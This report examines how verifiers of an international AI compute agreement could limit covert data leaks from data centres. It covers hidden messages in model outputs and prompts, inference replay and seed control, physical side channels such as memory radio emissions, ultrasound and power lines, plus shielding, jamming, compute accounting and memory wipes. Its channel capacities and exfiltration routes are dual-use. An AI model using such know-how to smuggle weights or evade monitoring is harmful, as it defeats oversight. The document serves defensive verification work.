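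Information theory has a standard way to measure this room. Let *p*ₜ be the probability that the permitted computation gives to the recorded token at position *t*, based on the inputs and the earlier tokens. The unexplained information *U* in an answer of *n* tokens is then:

*U* = −(log₂ *p*₁ + log₂ *p*₂ + … + log₂ *p*ₙ)

A token that the computation predicts with certainty adds nothing to an answer's score, a token with a probability of 50 per cent adds 1 bit, and a token with a probability of 1 per cent adds 6.6 bits. Because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, at most 2^*U* answers can have a score of *U* bits or less. A prover limited to those answers can therefore send at most *U* bits of hidden information.

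Suppose a replay predicts 98 per cent of tokens correctly and two alternatives are equally likely in the remaining cases. The average is about 0.16 bits per token. It falls to 0.04 bits at 99.6 per cent, the match rate for Llama-3.2-3B in the table. Predictions that use the gaps would lower the average further, because the gaps show where the near-ties are.

A budget for total deviation catches many small deviations that would each pass a test of single tokens. But ordinary rounding differences also use up part of the budget, and a prover whose machines give unusually repeatable results could use that part to hide a message.

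The paper describes three ways to repeat the computation without exposing confidential data:

- The prover's computers repeat it inside an enclosure that the verifier controls.
- The verifier's computers repeat it inside an enclosure that the prover controls.
- The prover supplies a zero-knowledge proof, so neither side needs an enclosure.

If the prover uses its own computers, it never has to load its weights onto someone else's hardware, but the verifier must check that nothing inside the enclosure helps the prover fake the result. If the computation runs on the verifier's computers instead, the verifier can trust the result more easily, but the prover has to worry about leaks. Current zero-knowledge proofs still require whole-number versions of the models. The paper includes a plan for a prototype but doesn't report a working system.

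### Making inference repeatable

The most direct remedy is to remove the rounding differences. Thinking Machines Lab did this with batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order however many requests the server is handling. Others have since made the approach faster:

| System | Time relative to standard settings |
|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab's kernels in vLLM, one test | 1.6 times |
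| Deterministic mode of SGLang | 1.6–6.3 times |
| Batch-invariant mode of vLLM | 2.8–10.3 times |
| Detent, tuned for each load | 1.04–1.17 times |

The first row comes from a forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which reports 42 seconds for a task that normally took 26. According to Cankaya, the same kernels reduce throughput by about 20 per cent. The other rows come from Xin and colleagues, who measured the time per output token on Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, each on four H100s. vLLM and SGLang are widely used open-source serving programs.

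Detent is faster because it keeps the fast kernels. Xin and colleagues noticed that many of these are already batch-invariant, and that differences arise when the software switches between kernels as the load changes. Detent finds the few settings that control which kernel is used and fixes them before the server starts. A prover could declare those settings along with its model. But the best settings depend on the traffic, and settings tuned for one type of work can make another take up to 4.2 times as long, so the prover would want permission to change them.

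*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, provides the best evidence from a large commercial model. It reports batch-invariant and deterministic kernels throughout the system, with "minimal performance overhead" that is negligible when the model writes answers. DeepSeek wanted these kernels for debugging and consistent training, so operators may adopt repeatable inference without a treaty. Together with the results for Detent, this evidence makes speed a weak objection to requiring repeatable inference.

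Operators could instead keep their ordinary kernels and log the settings that determine the rounding. Only the batch size changes while the server is running, so the server has to log it at every step. At one two-byte entry every 30 milliseconds, this takes about 2 GB per server per year. If the server processes prompts and generates answers in the same step, the log also needs the length of each request. The content of the other requests in the batch had no effect in Cankaya's tests.

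With ordinary kernels, the last digits of the results depend on the batch size, so a server's declared answers could reveal that it secretly processed extra requests. Logging preserves this evidence, which batch-invariant kernels would remove.

Batch-invariant kernels also remove a weakness of logging the batch size. The prover chooses that size, so it could pick one that makes a near-tie between tokens fall the way it wants, log it truthfully and still pass an exact replay. If 2 per cent of tokens are near-ties between two candidates, this could carry at most 0.02 bits per token, and probably much less, because one batch size affects every answer in the batch. Batch-invariant kernels are therefore the better choice for closing the channel in the text, but the verifier would then need another way to detect extra requests, such as an account of how much work the cluster could have done.

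### Replaying without the same chips

To replay a computation exactly, a verifier normally needs the same type of chip as the prover, but may not trust that chip. Cankaya built a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates how NVIDIA chips round numbers. In tests with Qwen3-4B, it exactly reproduced the values that four types of GPU computed for a main component of the model. It also matched all 71 million values that he compared in the more complicated attention component.

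The cost depends on the size of the sample. Cankaya assumes 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each and a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token:

2 × 10¹¹ × 3,200 × 6,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

Three modern server processors could do this many operations in a day. Cankaya expects that imitating the rounding would multiply the work by at least ten, which would take about 30 processors. He didn't measure that factor, and if the expert estimate of 10,000 times the original chip's resources is right, emulation would need far more computing resources.

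The sample consists of 50 complete batches of 64 requests, so the 3,200 checks aren't independent. If one batch in a thousand is entirely false, the sample has only a 5 per cent chance of including one.

The emulator is limited to NVIDIA chips and doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, although Cankaya found that these models need no new kinds of arithmetic. For now, a replay on the same type of chip inside a sealed facility is more practical, and emulation could serve as an occasional check on those chips.

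Speculative decoding complicates every kind of replay. In this common technique, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them together, which often makes inference 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast. The prover would have to declare the small model as well, and the facility would have to replay both. Some versions accept any draft token that is likely enough, which gives a sender more tokens to choose from. Neither Rinberg and colleagues nor Karvonen and colleagues tested speculative decoding.

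### Who chooses the token

Even a perfectly repeatable model leaves a covert channel if the prover can pick the seed. By choosing among 1,024 seeds, the prover can encode up to ten bits in each answer, and every version will pass the replay. Rinberg and colleagues therefore require that the seed come from a trusted source, that it belong to one request, and that the server can't keep restarting until it gets a convenient answer. In an agreement between states, the coin-flip protocol of the Secure Gateway Device could supply the seeds, as it does port numbers.

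Cankaya and colleagues suggest going further and letting the warden draw the token. The server would send the scores of about 50 candidates, and the warden would add enough noise to mask the rounding differences, choose a token and send it back. The exchange takes microseconds, while the model takes about 30 milliseconds to compute a token, so they estimate that it would slow generation by less than 0.02 per cent. Each GPU would send about 400 kilobytes of scores per second, or 640 Gb/s in total for 200,000 GPUs.

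This could work well even if the scores aren't exactly repeatable, as long as the server has to send them before it learns the warden's random numbers. Suppose a replay tolerates a difference of 0.01 in each score. When two tokens are tied, a prover that adds 0.01 to one token's score raises that token's chance of being chosen from 50 to 50.25 per cent. This bias carries only about 0.00002 bits per token, or about 7 kilobits per second for the whole cluster, even if every token were chosen from such a tie.

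The prover would have to keep all the scores for later checks, which roughly doubles the data it stores for each token. Every step of inference would also depend on the warden, so a fault in it would stop the cluster from answering. Nobody appears to have built such a device. Rinberg and colleagues propose a simpler measure, in which the server breaks near-ties by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order. The machines could still differ on whether two scores are close enough for the rule to apply, but this should happen less often than ordinary mismatches.

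None of these measures limits what a declared model is designed to do. If a developer trained a model to spell out its own weights in its answers, replay would produce the same answers and the check would pass. The verifier would have to discover that behaviour by testing the model before approving it.

### Hidden instructions in prompts

Replay tests whether an answer follows from the recorded inputs, but no computation can predict what customers will ask, so every prompt is unexplained information. By Cankaya's earlier figures, 200,000 GPUs receive about 11 Gb/s of prompts, nearly 300 times the estimated leak through the answers. An accomplice could hide instructions for secret work in a small part of this traffic.

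Cankaya and colleagues accept this gap, but the two directions aren't fully separate, because an accomplice who writes the prompts can also look for questions that produce many near-ties. The parties could limit the settings that customers may choose, especially the temperature, which controls how random the answers are.

Cankaya and colleagues mention that a warden could rewrite prompts and media files while preserving their meaning, but leave the idea to future research because it might make the answers worse. Rewriting would destroy a message hidden in the choice of words, but not an instruction contained in the meaning itself. It also can't safely change code, names, figures or quotations, all of which could carry a hidden message.

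Rewriting prompts could also take a lot of compute. Cankaya cites an average of about 5,400 prompt tokens and 600 answer tokens per request on the service OpenRouter, so a language model that rewrote every prompt would have to write about nine tokens for each answer token. A small model would need less compute, and it could skip conversation history that it had already rewritten, but both parties would have to trust it or replay its work as well. Images are better suited to rewriting, because a warden can recompress them or add slight noise without a language model, and most questions about a photograph don't depend on exact pixel values.

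## Physical channels that bypass the cables

Taps, wardens and replay cover only the traffic in the monitored fibres. If data can also leave a server by radio, through the floor or on a flash drive that someone carries out, a perfect record of that traffic proves very little. A verifier therefore needs an air gap around the machines, so that the tapped cables are their only connection to the outside.

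It is hard to guarantee that no data bypasses the cables, because the prover owns the building and could hide transmitters in its own servers. In May 2026, MIRI published a survey by Cankaya of the routes such data could take, together with a design for blocking them in existing data centres. The design aims to limit the leak to a few kilobits per second, which is much cheaper than stopping it entirely. At 5 kbit/s, leaking a model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each would take more than three years.

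### How noise limits a channel

The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the highest rate at which any physical channel can carry data reliably:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

*C* is the capacity in bits per second, and *B* is the bandwidth in hertz, the range of frequencies available to the signal. *S* and *N* are the power of the signal and of the noise at the receiver. Bandwidth determines how many separate pulses fit into a second, and the ratio *S*/*N* determines how many pulse strengths the receiver can tell apart. A signal 15 times as strong as the noise, in a band of 1 megahertz, can carry at most 4 Mbit/s.

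A defender can lower the maximum data rate of a physical channel by narrowing its band with a filter, weakening the signal with a metal wall, or adding noise with a jammer. This maximum holds however the sender encodes the data, so the verifier doesn't have to guess the encoding. Experiments are less reassuring because they only show the data rates people have achieved so far.

MIRI works out what it would take to hold a band of 1 gigahertz, roughly what a fast radio channel might use, to 1 kbit/s:

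log₂(1 + S/N) = 1,000 ÷ 10⁹ = 10⁻⁶

S/N = 2^(10⁻⁶) − 1 ≈ 6.9 × 10⁻⁷

That is about −62 dB, so the noise has to be 1.4 million times as strong as the signal. The capacity of the same band at other ratios shows why half-measures achieve little:

| Signal relative to noise | Capacity of a 1 GHz band |
|---|---|
| +30 dB | 10 Gbit/s |
| 0 dB | 1 Gbit/s |
| −30 dB | 1.4 Mbit/s |
| −62 dB | about 1 kbit/s |

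The first 30 dB of defence remove 90 per cent of the capacity, and the next 30 dB reduce the remaining capacity about 700-fold. Once the signal is well below the noise, every further 10 dB reduces the capacity tenfold.

The noise must also be unpredictable. An accomplice who knew the jammer's signal in advance could subtract it and recover the message.

### What the channels can carry

The table lists the fastest examples in MIRI's survey. "Ordinary" means that software alone can produce the signal on a normal computer.

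| Channel | Hardware | Capacity | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio from memory chips | Ordinary | 300 kbit/s | Receiver right next to the computer |
| Radio from memory chips | Ordinary | 100 kbit/s | Through 15 cm of concrete |
| Power line | Ordinary | 1 kbit/s | Software varies the processor's load |
| Magnetic field | Ordinary | 40 bit/s | 1.5 m, through a metal cage |
| Ultrasound in air | Hidden | 800 kbit/s | 0.7 m |
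| Ultrasound in air | Hidden | 180 kbit/s | 6 m |
| Vibration through steel | Hidden | 17 Mbit/s | 6.35 cm plate |
| Vibration through aluminium | Hidden | 2 Mbit/s | 5 cm plate |
| Power line | Hidden | several Mbit/s | Modems like those sold for homes |
| Voltage in cooling water | Hidden | hundreds of kbit/s | Estimate only |
| Vibration picked up by an optical fibre | Hidden | around 1 Mbit/s | Estimate only |

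Radio emitted by a computer's memory is the fastest channel that needs no special transmitter. In BitJabber, an experiment that Zhan and colleagues published in 2020, the signal reached about 3 metres from a desktop computer in a metal case and more than 8 metres from one with a glass panel. This range is short, but the prover can put a receiver in the next room.

Independent work confirms that AI chips radiate usable signals. *Kraken* (2026) describes measurements 25 centimetres from a graphics card and at one metre with glass in between. The radiation was much stronger at the frequency of the card's memory than at the processor's clock frequency, which supports MIRI's focus on memory. ModelSpy, an attack presented at a security conference in 2026, picks up the emissions of a working GPU from up to six metres away, according to Nanowerk (2026). Popular Science's *How hackers can break into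 AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* reports that the attack recovered an AI model's layer structure with up to 97.6 per cent accuracy, even through a wall. Nobody had programmed those GPUs to transmit, so a prover who wanted to send data could presumably do better.

The figures for hidden hardware mostly come from engineers who wanted fast links for legitimate purposes. Reaching 17 Mbit/s through steel required purpose-built transducers, which turn electrical signals into vibration, attached to clean, flat surfaces with a coupling gel. A worse path, through two thin steel plates with 10 centimetres of fluid between them, carried only 19.2 kbit/s. The rate between racks on a concrete floor would probably be lower still, although a state could spend years improving the equipment.

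The data rate for cooling water is the least certain. An experiment across layers of steel and water achieved 4 Mbit/s, but the signal crossed the layers instead of travelling along a pipe. For electrical signals in the water, MIRI assumes a band of 100 kilohertz and a signal 34 dB above the noise. With those values, the formula gives about 1.1 Mbit/s, compared with 1.5 Mbit/s in the survey. Nobody has tested either figure.

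Magnetic fields and heat carry data too slowly to matter much, so MIRI leaves both without a specific defence. Metal lets only low-frequency magnetic fields through, and these have little bandwidth. *ODINI* (2018) describes software on an ordinary computer that sent 40 bit/s through a Faraday cage, a closed metal box that blocks radio. Even purpose-built coils reached only 100 bit/s through a millimetre of aluminium.

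A person carrying a flash drive can move data out faster than most of these channels. Carrying out one terabyte a week averages 13 Mbit/s, while a channel at the tolerated rate of 5 kbit/s would take about 50 years to move the same terabyte. Guards and searches at the door are therefore as important as any electronic safeguard.

MIRI argues that there are finitely many physical media and that a defence can cover them all, but calls this a strong claim and asks readers to challenge it. A later paper, *SPECTER* (2026), fits the claim. It describes a new way to send data from an isolated computer by switching the power of its USB ports. The signals are changes in power and radio emissions, so a defence that blocks those media would not need to be designed for this technique.

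### Why an earlier estimate was so much lower

In his research note of April 2026, Cankaya called physical channels a "negligible risk", provided some basic defences were in place. He cited a data rate of about 1 kbit/s from computer memory at 3 metres, falling to 100 bit/s at 7 metres. A 30-kilobyte question and answer would take four minutes to send at 1 kbit/s, but less than a second at BitJabber's top speed.

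Part of the difference comes from the choice of experiments. The note considered published attacks in which malicious software turns an ordinary computer into a transmitter. *RAMBO* (2024) describes such an attack that uses the computer's memory. Most of these channels are slow. The fastest listed in *xLED* (2017) carried 4.8 kbit/s, over a USB connection. But BitJabber was already six years old when the note appeared, and *Mind The Gap* (2024) had included it in a survey of attacks on isolated computers, so Cankaya seems to have overlooked it.

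The later survey also assumes a more dangerous prover, one who can install hidden devices. The note pointed out that many attacks need speakers, screens or hard-drive lights, which GPU servers don't have. Their absence offers little protection if the prover can build an ultrasonic transmitter into a server. The higher figures for sound, power lines and fibres all come from allowing hidden devices.

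Both documents recommend shielding and jamming. The note treats them as cheap additions and leaves the details for later, whereas the survey shows that the taps would be easy to bypass without them.

### Metal walls and controlled noise

MIRI's example design puts an enclosure around each group of eight NVIDIA racks, 576 GPUs in all. Smaller enclosures would let fewer machines communicate unobserved, but would cost more.

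The walls are ordinary sheet metal. At the frequency BitJabber used, one millimetre of steel would in theory weaken a radio signal by more than 1,000 dB, so nearly all the leakage comes through seams, doors and openings. Astronomers face the same problem when they shield radio telescopes from computer noise. According to *EDGES-3* (2025), a metal box provides about 100 dB of shielding only if its builders weld the seams, space the bolts closely or fit conductive gaskets.

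The best evidence that a GPU cluster can run inside a Faraday cage comes from a telescope in Canada. *A GPU Spatial Processing System for CHIME* (Denman, Renard et al., 2020) describes 256 computers with 1,024 GPU chips in two shipping containers, each lined with a commercial Faraday cage that weakens radio signals by at least 110 dB. Power enters through filters, and coolant pipes enter through a brass plate. The optical fibres, which carry 7.6 terabits per second into the containers, pass through metal tubes an inch wide and a foot long, which are too narrow for most radio waves to get through.

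Heat was the main difficulty. Refrigerated air would have had to move through the shielding in large volumes, so the engineers cooled the machines with liquid. The air inside still ran about 14 °C warmer than outside, and Denman and colleagues expected to shut the system down around midday in the hottest weeks. The installation draws about 220 kilowatts in total. A single modern AI rack can use more than half of that, and MIRI's enclosure would hold eight racks.

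Newer telescopes use similar methods. *Overview of the Canadian Hydrogen Observatory and Radio Transient Detector (CHORD) Project* (2026) describes another shielded, water-cooled room for GPUs. *The Murchison Widefield Array Phase III upgrade* (2026) describes a shielded cabinet the size of two racks, with metal honeycomb that lets air through but blocks radio waves. In all of these cases, the owners wanted the shielding to work, but a prover might prefer a door that leaks radio waves.

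To estimate how much shielding is enough, suppose a hidden transmitter emits one milliwatt across a 1 GHz band, which is 84 dB above the thermal noise of a receiver at room temperature. With simple antennas, the signal loses about 46 dB over five metres. If a wall blocks another 100 dB, the signal arrives 62 dB below the noise (84 − 46 − 100 = −62), which allows about 1 kbit/s. With a cheap wall that blocks 60 dB, it arrives 22 dB below the noise, and the capacity is about 9 Mbit/s. A directional antenna would collect more of the signal and raise both capacities.

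Some enclosures built to NSA 94-106, an American government specification, reach 100 dB of attenuation over a wide range of frequencies. MIRI considers this too complicated to achieve around racks that need thick power cables, strong airflow and many fibres. It prefers a cheaper box with bent ducts, and uses noise to compensate for the weaker shielding. A jammer inside the enclosure points at the racks, metal sheets between the racks block short-range signals, and an antenna behind the jammer monitors for transmissions.

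The jammer would normally drown out the signals that the verifier's own antenna is meant to pick up. Military engineers call the solution "look-through", and it comes in two forms. The jammer can switch off at random moments while the antenna takes a reading, so briefly that a hidden transmitter cannot react in time. This is easier with sound, which takes about 9 milliseconds to cross three metres, than with radio, which takes 10 nanoseconds. Alternatively, the jammer can run all the time while the receiver subtracts the noise, which is known in advance. Engineers have reduced the noise by 39 dB this way with ordinary radio equipment.

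A hidden transmitter could stay just below the noise that remains after this subtraction. Its signal would be 39 dB weaker than the jammer's but could still carry about 180 kbit/s over a 1 GHz band. Reducing that to 1 kbit/s would require the metal between the racks to weaken the signal by another 23 dB, which seems achievable. A sensor that averages over a long time could also detect weaker signals.

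Combining shielding with jamming works less well against radio that leaves the enclosure. MIRI's formula divides the weakened signal by the full power of the jammer. This is right for a hidden receiver in the next rack, because the jammer points straight at it. But the jammer is inside the enclosure, so the outer wall weakens the noise as much as the signal. A receiver outside would therefore face roughly the same signal-to-noise ratio as one inside, unless the wall weakened both to below the natural background noise. The verifier would need better walls or a second source of noise outside them.

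The verifier's antenna also creates a risk for the prover. ModelSpy shows that a nearby antenna can reveal the structure of a model, and this one would sit within a few metres of the GPUs all year. In his system overview, Cankaya wants such sensors to send out only an alarm, and wants both parties to check at random that the sensors work as specified.

The limit also applies to each enclosure separately. A site with 100,000 GPUs would have about 174 enclosures, so if each one leaked 1 kbit/s, the total would be 174 kbit/s. Either the building's outer wall has to act as a second barrier, or the limit for each enclosure has to be much lower.

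### Power cables, pipes and floors

Every rack needs power, so nobody can simply cut this path. A filter can block high frequencies, but it must let the supply itself through at 50 or 60 hertz, and filters that waste little power also pass everything up to several kilohertz. MIRI calculates the remaining capacity for a 10 kHz band:

| Signal relative to noise | One cable | 64 cables of one enclosure |
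|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 10 kbit/s | 640 kbit/s |
| +20 dB | 67 kbit/s | 4.3 Mbit/s |

Filters alone would therefore fall far short of the target. MIRI proposes adding noise to the cables and having a sensor subtract it, as with radio. It expects this to reduce the covert capacity to tens of bits per second per cable. To limit the 64 cables to a combined 1 kbit/s, the noise on each would have to be about 30 dB stronger than the covert signal.

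That is plausible for a weak signal from a hidden modem, but harder if the signal is the load itself. *Bit2Watt* (2026) points out that an attacker could encode bits in the GPUs' power draw and read them from measurements of the supply, although it doesn't report a rate. No practical noise source could hide a swing of many kilowatts. Slow swings have little bandwidth, however. A 10 Hz channel with a signal-to-noise ratio of 1,000 would carry about 100 bit/s.

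Sound and vibration are easier to stop because they travel poorly between different materials. MIRI estimates that a single metal panel weakens airborne ultrasound by 88 dB and that each right-angle bend in a duct removes another 15 to 25 dB. Soft mounts under the racks and air gaps between the racks interrupt the path of vibration through the structure. The racks must not touch the enclosure, since the metal could conduct electrical signals as well as vibration.

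The design includes a physical break in the coolant pipe, where the water falls through air into a transparent tank inside the enclosure. This interrupts sound and electrical signals and would expose a cable hidden in the pipe. A connection to the enclosure's wall grounds the water. The break could be awkward to add to an existing site because cooling loops for AI chips are normally sealed and pressurised, so an operator might have to put it in an outer loop, behind a heat exchanger.

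MIRI suggests placing a plate of tempered glass under each rack to deter anyone from drilling up into a server from a tunnel, because the glass would shatter.

### Extra light in the monitored fibres

Data could also leave through the tapped fibres themselves. A modified transceiver could add a faint signal at a wavelength that the tap doesn't register, or vary the polarisation of the light. A prover could also use a fibre as a microphone, with a hidden transducer that sends data by shaking the cable, without altering the light source. Commercial instruments detect vibrations along kilometres of fibre at frequencies up to 50 kHz.

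The reliable remedy is to let none of the prover's light leave the enclosure. Equipment the verifier controls re-sends the data with its own laser instead, as the warden does at the edge of the data centre. If the enclosure contains everything needed to answer users, a few transceivers are enough.

Large training runs need far more transceivers, because racks in different enclosures constantly exchange gradients. MIRI estimates that each enclosure would need hundreds of fast ones, costing at most a few per cent as much as the servers. Where that is too expensive or the parts are scarce, a single sensor could switch at random between many fibres and check for unusual light. The verifier would keep the sensor's exact abilities secret, so that the prover could never be sure which signals would escape detection. This could deter the prover from using a covert channel, but it wouldn't limit the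 channel's capacity.

### Looking for hidden devices

The figures for hidden hardware matter only if the devices survive inspection. MIRI describes several levels of inspection, each more disruptive than the last:

- Inspectors switch on a transmitter inside the enclosure and measure what leaks out, which takes little time and could cover most enclosures.
- Opening a server interrupts its work but reveals undeclared drives, antennas and transducers.
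- X-rays show whether the inside of a component differs from a known good example, a method that the electronics industry already uses to find counterfeits.
- Taking a device away and destroying it gives a laboratory unlimited time to search.

An ultrasonic transmitter is relatively easy to find, because it has no legitimate purpose in a server and has to touch the air or the frame. A device built into a chip or a circuit board is much harder to find. MIRI says it doesn't know whether the inspector or the smuggler has the advantage in that case.

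Random sampling helps less here than with hashes. A site with 100,000 GPUs has about 1,400 racks. If the prover has altered a tenth of them, inspectors who destroy ten at random have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one altered rack. If it has altered only one, the chance falls to 0.7 per cent, yet one good transmitter could exceed the limit. Inspectors could improve the odds by concentrating on cheap parts in which a transmitter is easy to hide, such as power supplies and cables.

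### What containment would cost

MIRI estimates that the parts for one enclosure cost $35,000 to $150,000, roughly 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the price of the eight racks inside, which cost about $32 million. The raw steel for the walls costs only $310 to $445. The power filters are probably the largest item and explain much of the wide range, because manufacturers now build them to order, largely by hand. All the prices assume mass production for clusters worldwide. Re-sending a training cluster's optical signals could cost more than everything else in the enclosure.

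The estimate also leaves out people and inspections, which may well cost more than the parts. The parts for the site with 100,000 GPUs would cost $6 million to $26 million, while destroying ten racks would cost about $40 million each time. Guards would also have to watch the site around the clock for as long as the agreement lasted.

Few operators could rely on their existing protection against emissions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that current standards rarely recommend sufficient protection, except for classified work.

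Opinions differ on how quickly operators could add such defences. To protect AI companies' models from the most capable states, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for radio shielding, conditioned power, shielded racks, X-ray inspection of components and at least two authorised people in the room at all times. It warns that operators have to plan these measures years ahead and can't retrofit them at short notice. MIRI, by contrast, thinks operators could add its defences to existing data centres quickly.

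Thiergart and colleagues want to keep secrets from an openly hostile intruder, for whom a few stolen bits of an encryption key could be valuable, whereas MIRI accepts a small leak and assumes a prover who fears being caught. This difference makes a faster retrofit believable for sheet metal, antennas and cameras, but less convincing for changes to the cooling and for the filters, which nobody yet makes in large numbers.

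### What nobody has tested

MIRI based its conclusions on three weeks of research, mostly in published literature. Nobody appears to have built the complete enclosure, and no team of specialists has tried to get data out of one. MIRI expects the parties to an agreement to want the enclosure built and tested in this way before they rely on it.

Later work has not filled the gap. Cankaya's system overview still lists the main pieces as open problems: a demonstration of look-through jamming on real hardware, filters that can be mass-produced, and tamper-evident enclosures that workers can install quickly. He thinks electrical engineers could test the jamming with little more than household electronics. The independent studies from 2026 mostly add evidence that computers leak, and the telescopes show that strong shielding is practical for machines whose owners cooperate.

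If an agreement had to start before those tests, MIRI would first defend against the channels that need no hidden hardware, which are radio from ordinary components and signals in the power lines. The verifier could add the other defences as production grew, depending on what it suspected.

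## What a small leak would still allow

With a warden, replay and shielded enclosures in place, some data could still leave a cluster unnoticed. Published estimates of how much range from 100 bits to 40 million bits per second, and the consequences differ just as widely:

| Leak rate | Time to move a 1 TB model | Time to move a 70 GB model | Text per day at 16 bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bit/s | 2,500 years | 180 years | 540,000 tokens |
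| 1 kbit/s | 250 years | 18 years | 5.4 million tokens |
| 5 kbit/s | 51 years | 3.5 years | 27 million tokens |
| 100 kbit/s | 2.5 years | 65 days | 540 million tokens |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 6.5 days | 5.4 billion tokens |
| 40 Mbit/s | 2.3 days | 3.9 hours | 216 billion tokens |

The lowest rate is an estimate for a well-defended network edge, a few kilobits per second is the target for MIRI's enclosures, and the highest rate is an estimate for messages hidden in a model's answers. Sixteen bits per token is a cautious figure, because a sender who compressed the text to about one bit per token could send 16 times as many tokens.

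### Models are large and answers are short

At a few kilobits per second, stealing a large model would be pointless, because it would be obsolete long before all the weights had been sent. Training across several sites would also be impractical. The compressed update for a 671-billion-parameter model is about 9 GB, so sending it once would take 170 days at 5 kbit/s, compared with half an hour at 40 Mbit/s.

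A low cap also prevents the cluster from covertly serving many users. Cankaya considers a cluster of 100,000 GPUs that produces 100 million tokens per second. Smuggling out 0.1 per cent of that output would require 1.6 to 3.2 Mbit/s, and even 0.01 per cent would require at least 160 kbit/s. A leak of 1 kbit/s carries about 62 tokens per second, enough to serve two people.

Smaller files are harder to protect. If the added weights from a LoRA fine-tuning run take up 100 MB, they could leak out in nine days at 1 kbit/s, and anyone who already had the base model could then use them.

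Secret research is the hardest case because its result can be short. Ten bits are enough to identify one of 1,000 candidate designs. A 5,000-word report on a new algorithm is about 6,700 tokens and would take less than two minutes to send at 1 kbit/s, or 18 minutes at 100 bit/s. One per cent of the cluster's capacity, used for a day, could produce 86 billion tokens of reasoning to support that report.

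A secretly trained model could also stay in the cluster, receive questions hidden in ordinary prompts and send back brief answers. At 1 kbit/s, it could send about 800 reports of that length a day.

Cankaya and colleagues also see the main remaining risk in secret computation combined with very small signals. They add that practically all meaningful results are far too large for channels with very low bandwidth. That is fair for the faked failures they analyse, which would take almost three months to transmit the 5,000-word report, but it isn't true at 100 bit/s. Cankaya's overview leaves it to specialists in threat modelling to determine how much secret work would be enough to matter.

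### Two estimates 400,000-fold apart

The lowest and highest rates in the table are both estimates of leaks through taps at the edge of a data centre, and Cankaya is the lead author of both. His research note estimates the leak at about 100 bit/s and calls the underlying numbers "informed guesses at best". The paper on the Secure Gateway Device, published the same year, estimates it at about 40 Mbit/s.

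The size of the cluster explains only a small part of the difference. The paper assumes twice as many GPUs as the note, each producing twice as many tokens. With the note's cluster, the paper's method would give:

10^8 tokens/s × 0.1 bits = 10 Mbit/s

The remaining factor of 100,000 comes from different assumptions about replay. In the note, Cankaya assumes that a verifier who has recorded the inputs can work out exactly what the outputs should have been. The text of an answer then cannot carry a hidden message, and the only data left to count are values that nobody can recompute, such as chip temperatures and precise timestamps. The paper assumes that replay must tolerate small deviations, which leave about 0.1 bits per token. To limit the text channel to 100 bit/s in the note's cluster, replay could leave no more than one unexplained bit per million tokens.

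Cankaya achieved exact replays in later tests, which partly supports the note's assumption. An operator could therefore move from the higher estimate towards the lower one by changing its software and records.

Exact replay alone would not bring the total down to 100 bit/s, because 100,000 GPUs could still leak 333 bit/s under the strict rule for temperature readings described earlier. Opening and closing connections could add more. The note's figure is best read as a target, and the paper's as an estimate for replay that tolerates rounding errors. A few kilobits per second seems a more realistic goal for a system with exact replay and strict rules. Nobody has checked either figure against the real traffic of an AI data centre, and Cankaya calls this the most important unknown in judging whether taps at the edge are enough.

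### Accounting for computing time

If the verifier can't rule out a leak of a few kilobits per second, it needs evidence that the chips had no time for secret work. Cankaya proposes simulating the prover's hardware to estimate how much memory, memory traffic and arithmetic the declared work required. The verifier would compare this estimate with the tokens or gradients the cluster produced.

Suppose 100,000 GPUs could each produce 2,000 tokens per second with the declared model, but the taps record only 180 million tokens per second across the cluster. The missing 10 per cent equals the output of 10,000 GPUs. The cause could be maintenance, low demand overnight or secret work. In 88 days, 10,000 GPUs provide as many GPU-hours as Meta's Llama 3 cluster did in the 54 days for which Meta reported failures. An error of 10 per cent in the estimate of the cluster's capacity could therefore hide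 a serious training run.

The maximum output also depends on how many requests a server handles at once. Larger batches produce tokens faster, so a prover could declare small batches and use the spare capacity for something else. With ordinary kernels, the verifier can check the declared batch size against the rounding errors in the results and then calculate how fast the chips should have run.

While a model generates text, even a busy chip spends much of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory, which leaves its arithmetic units partly idle. Secret work that needed a lot of arithmetic but little memory traffic might fit into those gaps, so the simulation has to track memory and arithmetic separately.

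Cankaya's overview lists no published work on the complete method, only ongoing research by others. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores a more direct test, which gives a chip tasks that take a known amount of time and memory. A chip that was secretly doing other work should finish them late. The test doesn't rely on the GPU's own activity reports, which an operator could falsify, but it takes computing time away from customers.

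### Wiping the memory

Secret work also needs space to store its programs, model and intermediate results. A memory wipe removes them by making the prover fill every memory chip and disk with data that the verifier chooses. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations. A prover that kept some of its own data doesn't have room for all of the verifier's data, so it can't answer every question.

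In 2026, samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, described the first tests of this method by Amodo Design. The simplest version sends random numbers to the machine, but filling the 500 TB of memory and disks in a rack over a 400 Gb/s link would take two to three hours. Amodo Design instead has the machine generate the data from a short starting value:

1. The program assigns a 32-byte label to each location. Each label is a hash of the location's number and several earlier labels, so nobody can compute a late label without first computing those before it.
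2. The verifier calculates only the labels that it intends to ask for.
3. The machine has to answer each question within a time limit too short for it to recompute a missing label.

Amodo Design sets the limit at one millisecond. Its processor computes 40.9 million hashes per second, or about 40,900 per millisecond, so the program uses only labels that would take at least 65,536 hashes to recompute.

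This security takes a lot of computation, because most of the hashes serve only to make the final labels hard to compute. Filling 130 gibibytes (GiB) of memory as a single piece would require about 2,000 hashes per label and take 61 hours. Dividing the memory into many smaller pieces is much faster. From tests on an H200 server, Amodo Design estimates that wiping a GB200 compute tray would take 43 minutes, not counting its disks.

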